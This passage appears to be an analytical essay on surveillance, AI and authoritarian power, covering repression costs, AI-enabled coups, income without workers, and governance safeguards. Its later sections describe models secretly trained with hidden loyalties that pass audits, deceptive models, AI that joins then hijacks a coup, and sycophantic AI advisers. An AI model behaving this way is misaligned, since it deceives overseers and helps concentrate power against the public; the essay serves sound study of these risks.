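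China also sells such technology abroad. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes how Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition against its opponents after protests. In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published an analysis of more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied internet censorship and monitoring systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Democracies can also buy such technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and policing systems in countries including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and finds some of the same dangers in all kinds of regime, such as weak rules against misuse and staff who ignore safeguards.

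### How cheaper detection changes a ruler's choices

A ruler who can't tell his opponents from everyone else has to arrest many innocent people or spend enough on the whole population to keep it quiet. Suppose a town has n residents, k of whom are organizing protests. The ruler can spend s on services for each resident, or he can make arrests, each of which costs c. If a share p of the people he arrests are real organizers, he needs k/p arrests to catch them all. Repression is cheaper when

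ck/p < ns, or p > ck/(ns).

In an invented example, the town has 10,000 residents and 100 organizers, services cost $50 per resident, and each arrest costs $500.

| Share of arrests that catch an organizer | Arrests needed | Cost of repression | Cost of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 25% | 400 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

If surveillance raises the share from 5 to 25 percent, repression becomes cheaper than providing services. The state then makes fewer arrests, but everyone loses the services, including people who never thought of protesting. *To Repress or To Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) found this pattern in Chinese localities that adopted Golden Shield, an earlier digital police system. They spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods.

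A ruler can use better detection to look for more kinds of disloyalty, so it does not always make repression more selective. Police in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and official records. A leaked document shows that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in part of the region as suspicious, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

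Evidence from many countries links digital repression to regime survival, but it is less convincing than the Chinese study. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright examined 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, of which 37 collapsed. Those that survived had used significantly more digital repression on average. Governments that increased digital repression also tended to torture and kill more opponents, so it seems to accompany violence rather than replace it. The comparison can't show that the technology kept these regimes in power, since a rich and well-organized state can afford more surveillance and is also harder to overthrow.

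Surveillance of the public also does little to protect a dictator from his colleagues, who remove far more rulers than popular uprisings do. He can use the same tools to watch his officials, but that makes the people who run the tools more dangerous to him. Zhou Yongkang, whom Xi later had arrested, controlled China's police for years.

### Whether AI can tell a ruler the truth

AI might also solve the dictator's dilemma, which left Saddam Hussein with subordinates too afraid to report bad news. A ruler who could learn what people think from their messages, purchases and movements would not have to rely on anyone to tell him. But Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that people who know the government is watching censor themselves, so the data are least informative where repression is worst.

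Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of people oppose the ruler. When speech is fairly safe, 60 percent of opponents and 5 percent of supporters post criticism online, so a critic has a 57 percent chance of being an opponent. After a crackdown, only 3 percent of opponents and 1 percent of supporters still post criticism, so a critic has a 25 percent chance of being an opponent. Collecting ten times as many posts would not reveal the other 97 percent of opponents, because they no longer write what they think.

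A model can also learn the government's propaganda. In an earlier study, Yang and Roberts trained language software on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms. A ruler who relied on such a model might hear his own claims repeated as independent analysis. He could avoid this by keeping an uncensored model for himself, trained partly on foreign data. But its developers would still have to decide how it answers questions about his mistakes, and they may fear him as much as his ministers do.

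In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that autocracies also lack the free press and elections that would expose a system's errors. If police patrol a district because an algorithm rates it as disloyal, they will find more offences there, and the new data will seem to confirm the rating. Officials can also interfere with these systems. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described an AI system called Zero Trust, which looked for corruption by comparing officials' property, bank and other records. It had caught 8,721 officials, but several local governments had switched it off.

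The best counterargument is that physical measurements and payments are harder to fake than reports. Michael Greenstone and his co-authors found that when China replaced manual reporting of air pollution with automatic monitors, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher, which suggests that local officials had been substantially underreporting it. Even so, environmental officials in the city of Xi'an later stuffed cotton gauze into monitors to make the air look cleaner, and a court jailed them. Automatic data collection makes lying harder and easier to detect, but people still have to check the equipment for tampering.

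The protests of November 2022 show another limit of China's surveillance. After a fire killed ten people in a locked-down apartment block in Xinjiang, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demanded an end to Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi to resign. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, though police used phone data to trace people afterwards. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Xi may have had accurate figures on infections and lockdowns, but he seems to have learned how angry people were only when they protested.

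The same limits apply to the military. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to US intelligence, corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with lids that did not open properly. Sensors could have detected both faults. It would be much harder to predict whether an invasion force would keep fighting after heavy losses at sea, or how Taiwan's allies would respond. To judge those questions Xi needs honest advice from his generals, but Christensen warns that the new ones will have a strong incentive to send him only good news.

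## Advanced AI: what changes if rulers need fewer people

Every ruler in the earlier sections depended on people who could refuse him. Assad's soldiers went home in 2024, Mobutu's unpaid army ran from the rebels, and the head of the KGB joined the plot against Khrushchev. Even Xi needs officers to command his ships and technicians to run his surveillance cameras. Advanced AI might let a ruler replace many of these people with machines.

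An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses advanced AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that heads of state, senior military officers and the leaders of top AI companies are the most likely to stage one. It also argues that established democracies would be at risk. Coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but this loyalty and expectation would not restrain AI systems used in place of soldiers.

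The argument concerns AI that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond existing systems. AI has since become much better at some of these tasks, especially finding flaws in software, but no country has replaced its army with machines.

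### Machines that obey one person

Forethought describes ordinary ways that one man could gain an obedient AI army, even if no general meant to give him one. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. Its designers would probably train it to obey the law as well, but they might not settle what it should do when the law and the commander conflict. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may also disagree about what the law requires. The threat of war could push a government to deploy military AI before anyone has answered these questions.

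Suppose a ruler needs the support of 60 of his country's 100 armed units to seize power and keep it. If people run all the units, he has to win over 60 commanders. If 50 units are automated and obey him, he needs only 10 of the other 50 commanders. With m obedient automated units, he needs 60 − m of the remaining 100 − m commanders.

| Automated units that obey him | Human units he still needs | Share of the human units |
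|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Suppose each human unit has a 40 percent chance of joining him, whatever the others do. His chance of getting at least 60 units out of 100 is less than one in 10,000, but his chance of getting at least 10 out of 50 is over 99 percent. Real units watch one another, as Syria's did, so the true odds would be less extreme.

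The ruler's opponents are also worse off. If they too need 60 units to take over and govern, the 50 human units can't do it even if all of them rebel. The 10 human units he needs can't ask for much either, because 40 others could take their places. By the logic of selectorate theory, he would have a coalition he could reward little and replace easily, as Mobutu did.

The example understates the danger by assuming that the ruler needs 60 of the 100 units. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so automating a small part of the army near the capital might be enough. The example also overstates the danger by assuming that automated units can operate without people, when they need fuel, repairs and communications. If human crews could stop 20 of the 50 automated units, the ruler could count on only 30. He would then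 need 30 of the 70 units in which people could still refuse, or 43 percent.

Automating government offices could matter as much as automating troops. Governments usually lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law strictly against opponents while ignoring his friends' offences. Officials who now delay a bad order, refuse it or tell a journalist would no longer be involved. Forethought is especially worried about automation in bodies whose job is to check the leader, such as electoral commissions.

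### Hidden loyalties and unequal access

AI could also serve someone other than its apparent owner. An army might test a system carefully and find that it obeys the law and the chain of command, even though its developer has trained it to put one person's interests first when it matters. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees see how the AI builds the next model. Each generation of systems could then train the same loyalty into the next.

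The officials who owed their jobs to Stalin's Secretariat are a fairly close human precedent. But they were people, and some hesitated or turned against him. Researchers have already trained simple models to hide their aims, although Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to detect. It is uncertain whether detection will improve faster than concealment. An outside auditor would be at a disadvantage if the company had stronger AI.

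Another danger is that a few people will have much stronger AI than everyone else. The best models are becoming so expensive to develop that fewer organizations may be able to afford to build them. The first company to automate its own research might pull ahead of its rivals, and a government might merge all the leading projects into one for security. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, a few months' lead could mean a very large gap in capability.

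Access could narrow within a company too. Researchers now use powerful models in their work, but if AI replaces those researchers, only the executives may still have full access. The executives could use the models to plan a political campaign, find gaps in the constitution or break into military networks. They could also conceal how capable the models were.

Forethought supports these claims mainly with reasoning and short fictional scenarios, since there has never been an AI-enabled coup to study. Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access could each be dangerous alone, so its argument doesn't depend on being right about all three. But each also requires other people to miss or tolerate what is happening, often for years, and the earlier cases suggest that people quite often do.

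If such a coup succeeded, the new ruler could replace the people who had helped him with AI systems. Stalin and Hafez al-Assad removed allies who had become dangerous, but both needed other people to fill those allies' posts. Forethought also suggests that a ruler could direct AI systems to pursue his goals long into the future. This might help his regime outlast him, whereas personalist regimes have often collapsed when the leader died.

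### When income no longer comes from workers

A government could also stop needing its people without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer the law. Governments would automate these tasks because machines were cheaper and rival states were doing the same, so they could stop needing people without anyone intending it. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, similarly argues that elites in the past accepted wider voting rights and public education partly because they needed educated workers and loyal soldiers, and partly because they feared unrest.

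*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares income from AI with income from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would lose much of its financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed.

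A simple model separates the two reasons a self-interested ruler has for spending money on schools. Let c be what the schools cost, Y the extra output of the people they educate, and t the tax rate. Let s be the amount by which the schools reduce the ruler's chance of losing power, and V what staying in power is worth to him. He pays for the schools if

tY + sV ≥ c.

Suppose the schools cost the ruler 10 and add 40 to output, and he taxes output at 30 percent (these numbers are invented). The schools then bring in 12 in tax, which more than covers their cost. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only 8 to output, they bring in 2.4, which leaves him 7.6 short. He then funds them only if they also reduce his chance of losing power. If power is worth 200 to him, they have to reduce that chance by at least 3.8 percentage points.

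Oil states show how much this political reason can matter. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, lists Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

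Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers used welfare to win supporters away from an organized movement that wanted to overthrow them. In data from many countries, oil-rich states that faced such a threat had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after it began than oil-rich states that did not, although the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, probably because a government can't easily buy off people who want their own country.

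These findings count against the simple oil comparison, in which income that doesn't come from workers always leads to neglect. They also make the AI version more worrying. Oman's rulers shared their oil money because people could threaten them, and *Intelligence Curse* argues that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that threat. In the formula, s would fall towards zero, and the ruler in the example would close the schools. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives the opposition a cause, but this protects the programmes only if the ruler has some reason to fear the opposition.

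Oil seems to help dictators mainly against rivals who would set up a new dictatorship. In Good Authority's *How oil helps dictatorships survive* (2014), Frantz, Geddes and Wright report that when a country's oil income rose, the chance that a new dictatorship would replace the old one fell, but the country's chance of becoming a democracy hardly changed. They think the money buys the army's support. Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, find that large oil and gas discoveries cut a dictator's risk of falling by 30 to 50 percent, so a yearly risk of 10 percent would drop to between 5 and 7 percent. Researchers still disagree about how much oil strengthens dictatorships, and some find little or no effect. If oil does strengthen them, income from AI could pay for soldiers' loyalty in the same way, and AI soldiers would make that payment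 unnecessary.

The comparison has other limits. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can move abroad or bargain with the government. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their rulers may depend on a foreign supplier instead of getting rich from AI. On the other hand, oil runs out and its price falls, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, while *Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will keep improving and replace people in far more jobs.

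Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people have shared the benefits. *Intelligence Curse* cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Today's democracies would therefore start from a much better position than Zaire did. But *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the state gains power over people who live on its payments. Local officials in Hungary used this kind of power when they threatened to fire public workers who did not vote for Fidesz.

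AI may also give rulers new allies well before it makes allies unnecessary. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) notes that one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees China's AI sector, and that the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining entrepreneurs who are more independent. Businesspeople who owe their success to Xi could help him resist older elites, as officials he promoted already do. Kaire adds that nobody knows yet how far this will go.

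### An adviser trained to please

A ruler who replaced his ministers with AI might still be misled by flattery, as Saddam Hussein was. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

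*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a firm opinion to agree with a user. The researchers asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept the choices on which a model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation, in which the user preferred the opposite answer but gave no argument for it. The models reversed 5 to 56 percent of their answers, and more capable models generally reversed fewer. Reversals were most common on personal subjects such as education and relationships, and least common on the environment.

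These rates come from questions with no correct answer, so they don't measure how often a model would approve a disastrous war, but they can illustrate the problem. In the earlier example about Saddam's advisers, a plan had a 91 percent chance of being good if an honest adviser approved it. If an AI adviser with the same judgement drops 5 percent of its objections in response to what the ruler wants, that chance falls to 87 percent. If it drops 56 percent, the chance falls to 62 percent.

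Rank may make this worse. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that models defer more to people with higher institutional standing, such as a board-certified physician answering a medical question. It also discusses another 2026 study, which found that users' descriptions of their own expertise made little difference. The two results may be compatible, since anyone can claim to be an expert. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five models accepted an authority's wrong claim 34 to 76 percent of the time when the claim came before the question. They did so more often when several authorities agreed. A cabinet of frightened ministers would give an AI adviser the same kind of unanimous, mistaken advice.

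Flattering advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they didn't, and they were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

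Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the facts in the chatbot's answers and allowed for its flattery. When they told the chatbot to flatter more, it brought people together less, and people found it less useful. A sensible ruler could therefore gain a good deal from an AI adviser. He could also ask it the same question in a fresh conversation without revealing what he wants to hear, which Saddam could not do with his generals.

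But the participants in that experiment could not punish anyone for the chatbot's answers. A dictator's engineers would have good reason to train his AI adviser not to call his war a mistake, because he might blame them if it did. Asking many copies would not help much, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The AI would also work from reports written by the dictator's subordinates. An AI that honestly analysed the Iraqi army's false reports in 2002 could still have told Saddam that he was ready for war.

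### New guardians, unreliable machines and armed rivals

Automation may only shift the guardianship dilemma from soldiers to the people who train, repair and update the machines, since they could turn the machines against the ruler. It might even make the dilemma worse, because a plotter in a human army has to recruit other officers, while one engineer with full access might be able to disable or redirect thousands of machines alone. If five engineers have such access and each has a 2 percent chance per year of turning against the ruler (invented figures again), his yearly risk is almost 10 percent. If every change needs two of them to agree, and they decide independently, the risk falls to about 0.4 percent.

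The ruler therefore has a strong reason to require joint approval, watch his engineers closely, or give their work to AI too. This is the best reply to the objection, but only a partial one. Five people are much easier to watch than 60 commanders and their troops. If the head of the AI company is the one seizing power, he already controls the guardians.

Machines might also fail to obey. Companies still can't be certain that their models will behave as intended, and a ruler would have few chances to rehearse a coup. Forethought replies that its argument doesn't depend on solving this problem. A system with its own aims might go along with a coup at first and then take power for itself. This unreliability might deter a cautious general, but Saddam and Putin both started wars with poor information about their own armies. A ruler whose advisers were afraid to mention the machines' faults could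 make the same mistake.

Rivals would have AI too, and Forethought accepts that different groups could keep one another in check if everyone had similar systems. In late 2026 several companies have models of roughly similar strength, which makes a sudden seizure of power harder than it would be with one dominant company. But the balance might not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a leading country or company could make a temporary advantage permanent by being the first to exploit new sources of power. Similar models also don't give people similar power if only one side controls the weapons and the computers needed to run millions of copies.

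In peacetime, full automation may take decades, because armies buy equipment slowly and distrust weapons they can't control. War can speed this up, and in Ukraine it has made both sides adopt drones much faster than they had planned. Even partial automation can greatly reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs, as the example of 100 units shows. A slow transition would help mainly by giving officers, courts and legislators time to object while the government still needed them.

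*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself mean lasting disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts lasting disempowerment has to explain why the usual corrections would fail. For a personalist ruler, those corrections have included coups, mass protest, foreign invasion, lost elections and his own death. Loyal machines would most directly weaken coups and protest. They would protect him less against a stronger foreign state, which brought down Mobutu and Saddam. Elections removed Orbán because he accepted the result, and it is hard to say whether he would have accepted it with an army that could not refuse him.

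### Company rules, owners and governments in late 2026

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, addresses these dangers. Much like Forethought, it argues that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It says Claude should refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether they act openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do.

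The late 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was less specific about coups. It prohibited using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine human autonomy or erode people's participation in civic life.

Both documents are useful, but each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not every specialized one. Anthropic also uses it to ask Claude not to resist retraining, though Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. There are good safety reasons for this, since nobody can yet be sure that a model's judgement is sound. But whoever controls the training could then produce a model without the rule, so it matters a great deal who controls the company.

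On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a plan to sell shares to the public. Under the plan, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

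Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control, and on paper no single founder will have control either, unlike at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes. The seven founders are in some ways like an inner circle, and how well they constrain one another depends on whether they can still act together against the most powerful of them. The trust could be a stronger check, because its members don't owe their wealth to the share price and can replace most of the directors, but it has not yet had to overrule the founders in a serious public conflict.

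In February 2026 the US defence department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, and Anthropic went to court. A company can evidently refuse an order, as an officer can. But a government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, as Mobutu replaced his ministers. Having several suppliers protects a country from a company that wants to subvert its army, but it also makes it easier for the government to get round a company that objects.

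New laws could strengthen either side. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Outside evaluators would make a secret project harder to hide. The power to block training would check the companies, but an ambitious president could use it to favour a friendly company, so it would matter who made the decision and whether courts could review it.

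Rules for autonomous weapons are further behind. The Science Diplomat reported that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to draft them, and the governments have not decided whether they will be binding. None of these proposals yet limits how many armed machines one person may control.

### Safeguards and their precedents

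Forethought recommends that companies train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help people stage coups, give AI systems hidden loyalties or evade security. It wants outside auditors to examine models, their training data and the code that produced them. It also wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from secretly changing a model. Companies could, for example, require several people to review the code and give separate teams control of separate stages. Forethought also recommends that companies tell employees, legislators from all major parties and independent experts what their most powerful systems can do.

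Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, divide command over it, and avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers make one necessary. Several of these measures copy checks that worked, at least for a time, in the countries described earlier.

| Proposed measure | Earlier check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI refuses unlawful orders | Tunisian and Egyptian commanders declined to save their presidents in 2011 | Someone may retrain the AI |
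| Several people must approve large military operations | After 1964, different men held the two top Soviet posts | The leader may appoint all of them |
| Companies disclose what their systems can do and who uses them | Mexico's single term made any attempt to stay in office obvious | Knowing about a violation doesn't stop it |
| Legislators and auditors also get access to strong AI | Mexico's generals had their own troops when they agreed to share power | Dangerous tools may spread more widely |
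| Different developers supply the army | Rival forces stopped Rifaat al-Assad in 1984 | The government may drop a developer that refuses |

Syria's rival forces protected the dictator Hafez al-Assad from Rifaat, but they all answered to Hafez, so none of them constrained him. Similarly, five independent AI systems that all obeyed the same president would protect him from his suppliers but wouldn't limit what he could do to the country. Some of the people who approve large operations therefore have to be people he can't appoint or dismiss, such as judges or opposition legislators.

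The overseers also need power of their own, as Anne Meng found with African succession rules. An auditor who can only publish a report has less power than one who can block a model's release. Wide access to AI for planning and analysis might also help a legislature keep up with a president who has thousands of AI assistants. Forethought would share that kind of AI broadly but have several public bodies supervise AI that can design weapons.

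A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought hopes many potential usurpers are opportunists who would not try if a coup looked difficult. It also argues that powerful people who don't know which of them will gain control have a common interest in preventing a coup. They would have to act early, which Stalin's colleagues failed to do. Safeguards that slow down research or military operations will be easier to abolish in a crisis, so Forethought wants developers to reduce the delay and inconvenience as much as possible beforehand.

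More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. A president who wanted to crush a protest or uprising would then still need human soldiers, who might refuse.
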